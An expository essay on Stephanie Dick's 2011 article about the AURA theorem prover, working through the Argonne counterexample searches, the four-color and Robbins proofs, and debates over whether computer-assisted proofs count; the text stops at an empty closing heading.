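# Stephanie Dick's "AfterMath": Proof and Human-Machine Collaboration in Mathematics

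## What the 2011 article argues

"AfterMath: The Work of Proof in the Age of Human-Machine Collaboration" is an article on the history of mathematics published in September 2011 in *Isis*, the journal of the History of Science Society. It is about the Automated Reasoning Assistant, or AURA, a computer program for finding mathematical proofs. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and at Northern Illinois University developed AURA in the 1970s and 1980s. It drew logical conclusions, while most computers that mathematicians used in those years did arithmetic. Mathematicians settled several open questions in algebra and logic with its help.

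Stephanie Dick is a historian of mathematics, computing and the mind, and an assistant professor of communication at Simon Fraser University in Canada. She wrote the article as a doctoral student at Harvard. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2018), she finished her dissertation there in 2015, on minds, proof and computing in the postwar United States.

Dick (2011) states her thesis in the abstract of *AfterMath*. She treats the mathematicians and the program as one hybrid system, "humans+AURA", and credits it with new contributions to pure mathematics "by very untraditional means". She attributes those contributions to "negotiations" between the people and the program. She also claims that the negotiations changed mathematical intuition, which is roughly a mathematician's sense, before any proof exists, of what is probably true and which approach is worth pursuing.

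### Axioms, proofs and counterexamples

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians take as given. A proof is a chain of steps from the axioms to a new statement, the theorem, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Take an operation that combines any two objects x and y into one, and write the result x · y. Suppose the operation obeys two axioms:

1. x · (y · z) = (x · y) · z, so the grouping makes no difference.
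2. x · x = x, so combining an object with itself changes nothing.

It follows that x · (x · y) = x · y. The complete proof has two steps. The left side equals (x · x) · y by the first axiom, and x · x equals x by the second.

Proofs in journals are rarely this complete. As Ochigame (2023) points out in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, mathematicians hardly ever trace a published proof back to its axioms; they accept it if they believe that every step would hold up if checked. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof by deriving new statements from given axioms, and it can take only the steps that its fixed rules of inference allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) describes building one as turning a formal calculus into an algorithm, so that a computer can prove the calculus's theorems efficiently.

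The problem is efficiency. From the two axioms above, a prover can also derive x · (y · (x · y)) = x · y, then x · (x · (x · y)) = x · y, and so on without end, and nearly all of these results are useless. Argonne researchers knew this problem early. In the early 1960s, Alan Robinson worked out resolution there, a rule of inference for machines that combines two statements by cancelling a part that one asserts and the other denies. Beeson, Bonacina and colleagues write that Larry Wos, who had been at the laboratory since 1957, saw right away that the rule was powerful and that it badly needed strategies to control it.

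Now try a different conjecture about the same operation: that x · y = y · x, so that order makes no difference either. A prover might search for a proof of this indefinitely, and its failure to find one would settle nothing. A small table does settle it. Let there be only two objects, a and b, and let the result always be whichever object comes first:

| First object | Combined with a | Combined with b |
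|---|---|---|
| a | a | a |
| b | b | b |

Both axioms hold in this table, so it is a model of them, meaning a concrete structure in which they are true. But a · b is a, while b · a is b, so the table is also a counterexample to the conjecture. Therefore, no proof of the conjecture from these two axioms can exist.

### Negotiating with a program

Because a program has no interests to defend, "negotiation" between a mathematician and a computer makes most sense as a process that changes the terms both sides start with. The mathematician brings a question in a form that suits mathematicians, but the computer has a fixed set of inference rules and limited memory. So the mathematician rewords the axioms, supplies an intermediate result, or sets the program to discard long formulas, then runs it again and uses the output to decide what to try next. In the summary by Fenner Stanley Tanswell, who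 added the article to the Diversity Reading List, AURA changed the "material culture" of mathematics, the physical things people do it with, and that change led to the collaboration and negotiation.

In the abstract, Dick also lists experimental practices, nonhumans and nonmathematical modes of knowing, but does not define them there. Each term has a usual meaning among historians of science.

An experimental practice is a way of finding things out by trying them and watching what happens. A chemist repeats a reaction at several temperatures, and a user of a theorem prover can similarly run the same problem under several settings and compare the output, without a theory to predict which setting will work. Mathematicians have always tried things out on scrap paper, but these trials seldom appear in the published proof, and the usual picture of mathematics leaves them out.

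"Nonhumans" is a term from science studies, the field that examines how scientists work. It covers the instruments, animals and materials that affect what people come to know, such as microscopes and laboratory mice. The term doesn't imply that a microscope thinks. If a computer runs out of memory halfway through a search and the mathematician splits the problem in two as a result, the computer has helped shape the proof, and a history that mentions only the mathematician's ideas is incomplete.

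A mechanic can often tell correctly from the sound of an engine that something is wrong without being able to derive it, which is a nonmathematical mode of knowing. Someone who has watched hundreds of prover runs may know in the same way that a search will fail if it produces very long formulas in its first minute. This knowledge can't be put in a proof, but it may affect which proofs are found.

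Some of these claims are harder to establish than others. Readers can check the published papers to see whether people and program produced new mathematics. Establishing whether they did so through mutual adjustment requires some record of the failed runs. The change in intuition is the hardest to establish because there is little evidence beyond what people report about themselves, and people who have spent years on a program have reasons to think it taught them something.

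Dick later extended the claim about tools beyond Argonne. In the abstract of *Reformalism*, a conference talk on early artificial intelligence, Dick (2013) argues that automating proof changed mathematical objects as well as practices, and that much of the change came from the physical details of the computers and the Cold War setting of the research.

### Why the article addresses historians of science

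Little of this vocabulary would have surprised a historian of physics in 2011, because historians of science had been writing about laboratories and instruments for decades. Historians of mathematics mostly had not. The article appeared in a Focus section of *Isis*, a set of short essays on one theme, about how the history of mathematics and the history of science had grown apart. The historian Amir Alexander introduced the section. In *A dangerous preposition*, Steingart quotes his complaint that mathematics had passed for "a useful but ahistorical construct", and his view that the split resulted from the social and cultural turn in the history of science. Once historians cared mainly about the social setting of knowledge, they neglected mathematics because it seemed to have no such setting.

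In another essay in the section, *History of Mathematics and History of Science*, Mann (2011) looks for the cause in who writes the history. British historians of mathematics have very few dedicated posts and no taught postgraduate programs of their own, and people with other day jobs do most of the teaching. Most of these historians first studied mathematics or a mathematical science. Mann writes that practicing mathematicians often think of their subject as a solitary pursuit and as a body of necessary truths independent of social or cultural context. A historian who shares this view has little reason to ask what equipment mathematicians used.

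AURA is a good case for both audiences because the equipment is hard to miss, but it may be too favorable. Mathematics that a team does on a computer at a national laboratory will naturally look like laboratory science, and it doesn't follow that mathematics on paper does too. Dick's thesis about Argonne can still hold despite this objection. But historians would need cases with less machinery to support the Focus section's wider hope that they can study mathematics in general the way they study the sciences.

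Steingart explains the split differently, in a way that makes AURA look like a more important case. Steingart argues that the history of mathematics was never closed to social analysis. Dirk Struik's Marxist *Concise History of Mathematics* (1948) was among the most widely read books in the field, and E. T. Bell argued in 1951 that war had done more for mathematics than economic need had. In Steingart's view, historians went wrong by adopting mathematicians' own definition of mathematics while mathematicians were narrowing it. One of Steingart's examples is *Mathematical Reviews*, the main reviewing journal, where a committee was already worrying in 1962 that symbolic logic, computing and operations research had stretched the journal's scope. Five years later the journal adopted a policy against "routine applications of known mathematics", and the share of reviews in its applied sections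 fell from about 33% to 14%. AURA, a theorem prover, belongs to the areas that were in dispute, and Dick ignores the boundary by writing its history as a history of mathematics.

### Servant, collaborator or mathematician

AURA was meant to be an assistant, as its name indicates, but other researchers in the field wanted something else from the computer. In the abstract of *After Math*, a lecture at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, Dick (2017) writes that everyone working on automated theorem proving agreed that computers could contribute something new to mathematics, but that they "disagreed about almost everything else". They disagreed about what ought to count as a proof, what intuition and understanding are, and whether a computer could have any. Some saw the computer as a plodding servant (the word they used was "slave") that would take over the tedious parts of research. Others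 hoped for a mentor or collaborator that could offer a mathematician insight and direction. Still others expected that computers would in time do mathematical research on their own.

Each picture comes with a division of labor, as Dick noted in the abstract of a talk at Microsoft Research, and with a ranking of the tasks. Calling the computer a servant, for example, implies that some of the work is menial. In the abstract of a 2017 lecture in New York, Dick makes the stronger claim that researchers built their pictures of minds and machines into the architecture of their programs. One can look for this in the two earliest major published efforts, the Logic Theorist of about 1956 and Hao Wang's work of 1958, which are easy to compare because they tried to prove the same theorems. As O'Leary (1991) recounts in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, both took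 on the propositional logic in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Propositional logic deals with how "and", "or", "not" and "if" join whole sentences together.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist to search for proofs as a person might, drawing on the mathematician George Pólya's advice on problem-solving. To prove a statement C, the program worked backward, looking for an established result of the form "if B, then C" and then trying to prove B. It could also substitute one expression for another until the goal matched something already on its list. Popular Science reports that it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia* in a few hours. Dick told the magazine that Simon saw both human minds and computers as information-processing systems, and Ochigame quotes Newell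 and Simon calling them "species of the same genus". Critics at the time objected that the program relied on careful trial and error, with none of the guesswork and shortcuts that people use. The historian Ekaterina Babintseva thinks it resembled a human institution, and says it had "bureaucratic intelligence".

Wang, a philosopher and logician, used a different technique, which Paulson (2023), in *Hao Wang on the formalisation of mathematics*, identifies as what logicians now call a tableau method. Paulson calls Wang the creator of "the first truly powerful automatic theorem prover". The technique breaks a statement into parts until no part can be broken down further. If "if p, then p or q" were false, for example, then p would be true and "p or q" would be false, which would make p false as well. Since p cannot be both true and false, the statement is a theorem. For propositional logic,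 this procedure always ends with a yes or a no. It does not rely on hunches about which earlier theorem might help, and it is not designed to imitate how a person works.

Dick returned to Wang in "The Marxist in the Machine" (2023). According to Ochigame's summary, Wang stressed the differences between humans and machines, and among human minds, because his theory of reason drew on Marxist philosophy. The two programs therefore fit Dick's claim rather well. Newell and Simon thought that minds and computers were alike and wrote a program that imitated people, which Wang, who thought they were unlike, did not try to do. It is harder to judge how much Wang's philosophy explains his choice of method, since the logic behind it was available to anyone who read the logicians of the 1930s, and a programmer with no views on Marx could have chosen it just because it worked better.

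AURA came a decade or more after both, and fits neither pattern. Ochigame credits Dick's 2011 article with showing that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s already recognized how much "automated" theorem proving depends on moments of human insight, and infers that the line between automated and interactive proving was always blurry. Ochigame also writes that the work "inevitably" demands such moments. The history of one program can show where a person had to step in during the work at Argonne and what that person did, but it cannot establish that such moments are inevitable.

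## How mathematicians and AURA divided the work

The researchers behind one piece of the Argonne work published a record of what they asked the computer and why. In *Automated Generation of Models and Counterexamples and Its Application to Open Questions* (1978), Winker and Wos settled a question about the axioms of an unusual algebra and listed some of the computer runs behind one of their results. In *Generation and Verification of Finite Models and Counterexamples* (1979), Steve Winker, of Northern Illinois University, went over the same runs and gave more of the reasons for them.

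Winker called the program NIUTP. Beeson and colleagues list AURA as later than the NIUTP provers, but by 1982 Wos was crediting these results to AURA.

### Five axioms, perhaps too many

A ternary Boolean algebra is a set of objects with two operations. One of them, f, takes three objects and returns one. The other, g, takes one object and returns one. In the simplest example the objects are true and false, f gives the majority vote of its three inputs, and g swaps true and false. A. A. Grau introduced these algebras in 1947 with five axioms:

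1. f(v, w, f(x, y, z)) is always the same as f(f(v, w, x), y, f(v, w, z))
2. f(x, y, y) is always y
3. f(x, y, g(y)) is always x
4. f(x, x, y) is always x
5. f(g(y), y, x) is always x

Axioms 2 and 4 are easy to read as voting rules in which two matching votes win. In axioms 3 and 5, two opposite votes cancel and the remaining vote decides. Axiom 1 is harder to read, and lets one f pass inside another, much as multiplication distributes over addition.

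If one of the five axioms follows from the others, mathematicians can drop it and lose nothing. In 1969 a mathematician named Chinthayamma announced, without giving a proof, that axioms 4 and 5 follow from the first three. It remained to settle whether each of the first three follows from the other four, either by proving that it does or by finding a counterexample.

### The two rules of inference

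The program relied mostly on two rules. The first, paramodulation, is a general form of substituting equals for equals. The program takes an equation and a second statement, finds values for the variables that make one side of the equation match part of the statement, and swaps in the other side. For example, when w equals v in axiom 1, the left side begins f(v, v, ...), which axiom 4 reduces to v. Axiom 4 also reduces both inner terms on the right to v, which leaves f(v, y, v) and gives the new fact f(v, y, v) = v. The program found such substitutions by matching rather than by trying values one after another. Under the second rule, when one result was a special case of another, the program kept only the more general one.

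Hyper-resolution works on if-then statements. Given "if P and Q and R, then S" and separate facts that match P, Q and R, the program concludes S in a single step.

Winker used this second rule in an unusual way, to check models. Suppose someone proposes a model with three elements, a, b and c, and wants to know whether axiom 1 holds in it. Winker gave the program the facts that a, b and c are elements, plus the statement "if v, w, x, y and z are elements, then axiom 1 holds for them". Hyper-resolution then produced all 243 instances of the axiom, one for each way of assigning the three elements to the five variables. The program simplified both sides of each instance using the values in the proposed table and checked that they matched. Winker could therefore confirm a model with a prover built to find contradictions, without anyone having to write new code.

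### The log of seven runs

Winker and Wos wrote that they printed the log of the search for a model in which axiom 2 fails "to indicate the degree of our reliance on the computer". Its seven entries are a selection, though they include some tests that turned out to be unnecessary.

In the first entry, the program proved axioms 4 and 5 from axioms 1, 2 and 3, as Chinthayamma had announced. It also derived g(g(x)) = x, which means that g is its own inverse.

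The second run failed to prove axiom 2 from the other four. The program derived f(x, y, x) = x, but neither axiom 2 nor g(g(x)) = x. This didn't settle whether axiom 2 follows from the others, but it led Winker and Wos to look for a counterexample, and the absence of g(g(x)) = x suggested what kind. Axioms 1, 2 and 3 together imply g(g(x)) = x, so axiom 2 must fail in any model where axioms 1 and 3 hold and g(g(a)) is not a for some object a. Such a model could also be small, because it can be built from a alone by adding g(a) and then g(g(a)). A direct violation of axiom 2 involves two objects from the start, and might need a bigger table and more computer time.

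For the third run they added three equations, as guesses about the model's structure:

- Applying g three times has the same effect as applying it once: g(g(g(x))) = g(x).
- It makes no difference whether g comes after f or before it: g(f(x, y, z)) = f(g(x), g(y), g(z)).
- The last two inputs of f can change places: f(x, y, z) = f(x, z, y).

Winker explained that the aim was to add enough structure to specify a model without making axiom 2 true, so the guesses stayed close to what holds in a real ternary Boolean algebra. But the last guess was too close, since the program used it with axioms 3 and 5 to derive g(g(x)) = x, which the model had to avoid. The derivation can be done by hand. Swapping the last two inputs in axiom 3 gives f(x, g(y), y) = x, so f(g(g(y)), g(y), y) equals g(g(y)). By axiom 5, the same expression also equals y. They dropped the guess but did not test whether the first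 equation might cause the same problem.

The equation for the fourth run came from reading a proof of g(g(a)) = a from axioms 1, 2 and 3. The proof used one instance of axiom 2, namely f(a, g(g(a)), g(g(a))) = g(g(a)), and would fail if the left side equaled a instead. Winker also saw that f(a, x, g(g(a))) = a already holds when x is a, by axiom 4, and when x is g(a), by axiom 3. He therefore assumed it for g(g(a)) as well, although axiom 2 forbids it. The program worked out the consequences and found nothing that ruled out this approach.

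By the fifth run there was most of a table. Write b for g(a) and c for g(g(a)), and let g(c) be b. Three values of f were still undecided: f(a, b, b), f(a, c, c) and f(c, a, a). The program went through the instances of axiom 1 and got two of them, f(a, c, c) = a and f(c, a, a) = c. The first comes from a single instance, with a, c, b, a, c in place of v, w, x, y, z:

- The left side is f(a, c, f(b, a, c)). Axiom 5 reduces the inner term to c, which leaves f(a, c, c).
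- The right side is f(f(a, c, b), a, f(a, c, c)). Axiom 3 reduces its first input to a, and axiom 4 then reduces the whole expression to a.

So f(a, c, c) must be a, but axiom 2 requires it to be c. Another result of the run ruled out c as the value of f(a, b, b). Winker found that either of the other two values gives a valid model.

In the sixth run only one value was open, and the program supplied it. The seventh run verified the finished model.

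### A counterexample to check by hand

The model in the log is a little lopsided, because g sends both a and c to b and sends nothing to a. Winker and Wos also gave a more regular one, in which g sends a to b, b to c, and c back to a. The value of f depends on its first two inputs as follows:

| First input | Second input is a | Second input is b | Second input is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | the third input |
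| b | the third input | b | b |
| c | c | the third input | c |

The entry in row a under b shows that f(a, b, b) = a. Axiom 2 fails because it requires f(x, y, y) = y, which would make this value b.

The other four axioms also hold, and they can be checked quickly because the whole table follows one rule: f returns its third input if the first input is g of the second, and otherwise returns its first input. Winker and Wos wrote that one can verify the axioms by a tedious examination of all the triples. Axioms 3, 4 and 5 are immediate from the rule. Axiom 1 has two cases. If v is g(w), then f(v, w, anything) is that third input, and both sides become f(x, y, z). If v is not g(w), then f(v, w, anything) is v, so the left side is v and the right side is f(v, y, v), which is also v. This argument replaces 243 checks with two and, unlike those checks, shows why the axiom holds. The program had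 no step for noticing such a pattern.

A small change to the rule shows that axiom 3 does not follow from the other four. Now f returns its first input if the first two are equal, and its third input otherwise. Since c is g(b), axiom 3 requires f(a, b, c) to be a, but the new rule gives c. The other four axioms still hold. Winker and Wos gave another three-element model to show that axiom 1 is also independent.

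Nothing smaller would have worked. Suppose there are two objects and g(a) = a. Then x = f(g(a), a, x) = f(a, a, x) by axiom 5, and this equals a by axiom 4, so every object would be a. Therefore g has to swap the two objects, and axioms 4 and 5 then fix all the values of f. The result is majority voting, which satisfies all five axioms.

Axioms 4 and 5 follow from axioms 1, 2 and 3, but none of the first three follows from the other four.

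### Kaplansky's question

The algebraist Irving Kaplansky suggested a harder problem, about semigroups. A semigroup is a set with an operation for which grouping makes no difference, as in the first axiom of the earlier example. Winker, Wos and Lusk (1981), in *Semigroups, antiautomorphisms, and involutions*, define an antiautomorphism as a one-to-one mapping H of the semigroup onto itself that reverses the order of combination, so that H(xy) = H(y)H(x). Spelling words backward does this to strings of letters. An antiautomorphism is an involution if applying it twice gives back the original, as reversing a word does. Some semigroups have no antiautomorphism. In the earlier two-object counterexample, the result is always whichever object comes first, so H(a · b) is H(a) but H(b) · H(a) is H(b). H would therefore have to send a and b to the same object, which a one-to-one mapping cannot do.

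Kaplansky asked whether a finite semigroup can have an antiautomorphism but no involution. Such semigroups exist, and the smallest have seven elements. There are exactly four of that size.

Beeson and colleagues explain that it is easy to ask for an antiautomorphism that does not undo itself, but much harder to state conditions that guarantee that no other antiautomorphism does. A set of seven elements has 232 rearrangements that undo themselves, counting the one that moves nothing, and none of them can be an antiautomorphism. General reasoning narrows the search. For instance, if applying H six times returns every element to its place, then applying it three times is an antiautomorphism that undoes itself. By the same argument, the number of applications needed to return every element to its place must be a multiple of four for every antiautomorphism of the semigroup.

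Winker and Wos had warned in 1978 that phrases such as "for all functions f" were a sign of a problem their method had no mechanism for. "No involution" is such a phrase, because it is a claim about every possible H. This may be why people did more of the work here. Winker and colleagues say that the program "did not calculate the solution directly", but gave invaluable help in generating and examining models. Beeson and colleagues say that these models eventually led to a solution "by hand".

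### Tool or collaborator

The Argonne researchers never settled on one description of AURA's role. In 1979 Winker called the prover a "logical calculator" and wrote that the user "made the intelligent decisions". *Automated reasoning system* (1981), a conference paper from the same two institutions, introduces the program as a "useful research tool", though it also credits the program with solving open problems. In 1982 Wos described the proper role of a theorem prover as "colleague and assistant". He was trying to win over people who doubted that automating deep reasoning had any value, so he had a reason to choose a word as grand as "colleague".

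The 1981 statement that the program did not calculate the solution directly can support Wos's use of "colleague", though it also looks like an admission next to that word. A program written only to list seven-element semigroups and test each one would have calculated the answer directly, and few people would call it a colleague. Winker, Wos and Lusk were stressing that theirs was a general prover and that it helped people who were still working out what to look for.

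The best argument for calling AURA a "tool" is that people made the choices. Each change of direction in the log has a human reason behind it. In the third run the program derived g(g(x)) = x, a valid theorem that was a problem only because of Winker's plan, which the program could not take into account. People also had to find the shortcuts. Winker estimated that computer time became expensive between 500 and 5,000 instances of an axiom, and a four-element model has 1,024 instances of axiom 1. Winker cut that number to 128 by working out which instances symmetry and the other axioms made redundant.

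Someone who prefers "collaborator" can reply that Winker and Wos based their choices on the program's output. What the second run failed to derive led them to look for a model in which g(g(a)) differs from a, and what the third run derived led them to drop an equation. In a 1983 conference paper, *Automated reasoning: real uses and potential uses*, Wos made the stronger claim that the people who answered these questions would not have done so without the program. Winker also said that the program helped in working with an unfamiliar set of axioms. But people can depend on a tool without it being a collaborator, as Galileo depended on a telescope to find the moons of Jupiter.

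Dick's abstract uses the word "negotiations", which fits only if both sides change their terms. During these seven runs, Winker and Wos revised their equations and their target while the program stayed the same, and they were proud that the work had needed no new programming. Over a longer period the program changed too. They invited readers to send in open questions, partly because new problems would help them refine the method, and they expected to alternate between solving problems and building better procedures. "Negotiation" is a reasonable word for the two decades that Dick's article covers, but a poor description of a single search.

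The log reads most like a series of experiments, and Winker and Wos called their runs "computer experiments." They set up a condition, ran it, and used the result to choose the next condition. Winker also developed a rule of thumb from the runs. A run on a partly finished model counted as "promising" if it did not force two different elements to be equal, and every promising run so far had led to a valid model. Winker doubted that this would always happen but had no proof either way. Such knowledge, gained by watching runs, is the clearest support in the Argonne papers for what Dick calls nonmathematical modes of knowing in her abstract.

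Winker expected programs to take over some of the decisions that people were making. The 1979 paper includes a flowchart for a model search as a possible plan for automating more of the process. The argument that the program was only a tool depends on people having made those decisions, so each decision that a later program took over would weaken the argument.

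## Whether a machine's proof counts

People could accept the Argonne program's result about ternary Boolean algebras without trusting the program, because the counterexample fits in a small table that a person can check in a few minutes. In 1976, two years before Winker and Wos published that table, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a far more famous result, a proof of the four-color theorem that no person could check. Their announcement started an argument about whether a computer's work can be part of a proof.

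### The four-color theorem

Four colors are enough to color any map so that regions sharing a border have different colors. Regions that meet only at a point may have the same color. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), the problem dates to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was coloring a map of English counties and noticed that four colors were enough.

Appel and Haken took their strategy from a failed proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Kempe supposed that some maps need a fifth color and considered the smallest of them. If any region is removed from this map, four colors are enough for the rest. He tried to show that a region could always be put back without a fifth color, which would contradict the supposition. Every map has a region with at most five neighbors, so he only had to consider regions of that kind.

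If the gap has three neighbors or fewer, one of the four colors is free. Suppose instead that it has four neighbors, colored red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Consider the regions that can be reached from the red neighbor by a path of alternating red and green. If the green neighbor is not among them, swapping red and green in all these regions frees red for the gap. If it is, the path between the two neighbors forms a closed loop with the gap, with the blue neighbor on one side and the yellow one on the other. No path of alternating blue and yellow can cross that loop, so swapping blue and yellow in the regions that such paths reach from the blue neighbor frees blue.

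Percy Heawood discovered eleven years later that when a region has five neighbors, Kempe's swaps can interfere with each other and leave the same color on both sides of a border. Appel and Haken replaced the five-neighbor case with a list of fewer than two thousand larger arrangements of regions. They had to show that a smallest bad map must contain at least one arrangement from the list, and that it cannot contain any of them. A computer checked the second claim one arrangement at a time.

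People could follow the strategy of Appel and Haken's 1976 proof but not its calculations. UNH Magazine reports that nobody has found a way for unaided people to check them fully. The written part was also hard to read. Appel and Haken wrote in 1986 that a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the list of arrangements to 633 in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997). As far as they knew, nobody had independently checked even all of the part that Appel and Haken meant people to check by hand. Some of the doubt about the proof therefore had little to do with computers.

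### The Robbins problem

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 E. V. Huntington gave three equations from which all its laws follow. Two of them state that order and grouping make no difference to +. The third is:

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

In words, x is the same as "x and not y, or x and y". Herbert Robbins conjectured soon afterward that a simpler equation could take its place:

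n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here x is the same as "(x or y) and (x or not y)". Any structure that obeys this equation and the first two is a Robbins algebra. The problem was to show that Huntington's equation holds in all Robbins algebras, or to find one where it fails. Robbins and Huntington couldn't solve it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it.

Winker brought the problem to Wos in 1979. In a profile of Wos, Obermiller (1997) writes that Wos suggested adding conditions to see which would settle it. When Winker asked what that would tell a mathematician, Wos replied, "Nothing. But as a gambler it tells you a lot."

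One such condition is that two negations cancel, so that n(n(x)) = x. Huntington's equation then takes two steps:

1. Apply n to both sides of Robbins's equation. The two outer negations on the left cancel, which leaves n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) = n(x).
2. Put n(x) in place of x throughout. The right side becomes n(n(x)), which is x, and the whole line is now Huntington's equation.

But nobody knew whether two negations cancel in every Robbins algebra, so weaker conditions were more useful. Winker proved by hand, with insight from the prover's searches, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains some C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). It remained to show that every Robbins algebra contains such a pair.

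EQP, a newer Argonne prover written by William McCune, showed this in October 1996. The search took about eight days on one processor, as McCune (1996) describes in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*. EQP started from Robbins's equation and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x), and derived a contradiction. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune's warning that this was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". McCune made many runs, checking the output and adjusting the settings between them, much as Winker and Wos had done.

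The proof has 15 steps, and Obermiller reports that McCune and several outside mathematicians checked it by hand. McCune still wanted a second kind of check, because "proofs found by programs are always questionable". EQP couldn't output its proof in enough detail, so McCune used that proof to guide another prover, Otter, to a more explicit one. A short program, simple enough for people to inspect, then checked Otter's version.

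Marciszewski notes that McCune commented on a difference from the four-color proof in the first draft of a press release. The US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, later pointed out, without naming that theorem, that earlier attempts on famous theorems had used special-purpose software. EQP was a general-purpose program, and its proof was short enough to verify by hand. Being able to verify the proof by hand matters more. No person could retrace EQP's eight days of searching, but nobody needs to, because the dead ends are not part of the proof, whereas Appel and Haken's calculations are part of theirs.

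### Does a computer bring experiment into mathematics?

Thomas Tymoczko, a philosopher at Smith College, thought that the four-color proof changed what mathematicians mean by "proof." In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), he argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read through it and grasp it. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's proof, because one essential step consists only of a computer's output. People believe the output because they believe that the program is correct and the machine ran properly, and they know this from experience, as they know that a thermometer is accurate. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem means allowing experiment into mathematics.

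Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so completely that they write "Simon says" in place of a step. Readers on Earth would not call that a proof. Trust in a computer has better grounds, but in Tymoczko's view they come from engineering and physics. *Four Color Map Problem* (2000) describes a similar objection from mathematicians, who complained that they had seen only a program and the results of an "experiment".

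*The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection* (Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, 2017) describes two opposite replies. E. R. Swart, and separately Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, answered in 1980 that mathematics is just as empirical when people do it. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also relies on memory and on a record of usually getting it right. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that using a computer makes mathematics no more empirical. On either view, a proof has the same standing whether or not a machine did some of the work.

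Kempe's mistake is good evidence for the 1980 reply. His proof was short and surveyable, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, but it was wrong. Heawood could find the error by reading the argument, whereas a fault in a computer run may not be visible in the written proof. Running the calculation again with a different program on a different machine largely makes up for this. Tymoczko's argument has therefore not held up well as a claim about certainty, though it is stronger as a claim about what else people get from a proof.

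The argument about experiment doesn't apply to the Robbins proof, because a reader who distrusts EQP can check the 15 steps without it. So Tymoczko's objection applies to calculations that people can't check, and a computer may find a proof that contains none.

But a reader can check all 15 steps without seeing why the theorem is true. Two years later, the philosopher Brandon Fitelson still thought the proof needed work, and published *Using Mathematica to Understand the Computer Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (1998). Other proofs found by programs are easy to understand. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove mention an early geometry program by Herbert Gelernter, which proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles by matching the triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. People grasp this proof at once and tend to find it ingenious, though the program could not appreciate it.

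### Ochigame's standards of proof

"Surveyable" thus covers two abilities, and a person can have one without the other. Ochigame distinguishes them with names borrowed from the philosopher Ian Hacking. A proof meets the Cartesian ideal if a person can, after some study, hold all of it in mind at once. It meets the Leibnizian ideal if every step is written out so that someone can check it mechanically, line by line. Few published proofs meet either ideal. In practice, mathematicians settle for understanding the general strategy and following one part at a time, and they often leave the hardest parts to specialists they trust.

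The strategy of Appel and Haken's computer proof is fairly easy to follow, but readers can't check its steps by hand. A patient reader can check the steps of the Robbins proof, also found by computer, though its strategy is hard to see.

Ochigame thinks proofs like Appel and Haken's required a new standard, under which a person understands both the strategy and the program that went through the cases. Many mathematicians accept such proofs but still do not like them. *On the Four Color Problem* objects that even if everything Appel and Haken claimed is correct, they did not explain why the answer is four. Better computer proofs have not done much to resolve this complaint. A team that includes the graph theorist Carsten Thomassen posted a new one in March 2026, which relies on 8,202 arrangements. According to Quanta Magazine, it gives a much faster method of coloring maps and has taught mathematicians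 a good deal about the structure of the graphs involved. Thomassen still wants a proof that does not use a computer.

Haken may have understood more than the proof could convey. Richard Lipton, who was at Yale when Haken lectured there, recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that Haken could usually see at a glance whether a smallest bad map could contain a given arrangement. Like the feel for promising runs that Winker developed at Argonne, this skill could not go into a proof.

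Another of Ochigame's standards is for formal proofs, which people write in a computer language using a proof assistant, software that can check every step back to the axioms. Ochigame also considers a standard that mathematicians might one day need for proofs that programs both find and check, and that perhaps nobody understands. In 2023 Ochigame knew of no important theorem that a computer had proved first with only limited human guidance. The Robbins theorem was probably the best candidate, but it doesn't qualify if Winker's conditions and McCune's repeated runs count as more than limited guidance.

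### What a formal proof leaves to people

In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem in the proof assistant Coq. This largely settled the worry about reliability, because readers now had to trust only a general checker that many people had used and tested on other mathematics, rather than a program written for one problem.

They also had to trust that Gonthier had encoded the right theorem. If two regions counted as neighbors when they touched even at a single point, the encoded statement would be false, because five slices of a pie all touch at the center and would need five colors. A definition that is too narrow is more dangerous. If the definition of a map allowed only grids of squares, the theorem would be true and easy to prove. A proof assistant would accept a correct proof of it, and only a person who knows what the theorem is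 supposed to mean could catch the mistake.

In current research, the definitions are much harder to compare with what people meant. Ochigame's example is the perfectoid space, which the mathematician Peter Scholze introduced. Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot encoded its definition in the proof assistant Lean in 2020. They needed thousands of lines of other definitions and theorems before they could state it, and they had to check the code closely against Scholze's paper.

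Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that a proof adds to confidence in a theorem only after people have read it, discussed it and used it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reached a milder conclusion in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of computer proof. He wrote that "trust in the computer cannot entirely replace trust in the human collectivity" (quoted in Martin and Pease, *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, 2013). MacKenzie's conclusion fits these cases better. McCune's checking program gave good reason for confidence in the Robbins proof before many people had read it, but no program could have confirmed that the equations were the ones Robbins had in mind.

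### One logic for all of mathematics

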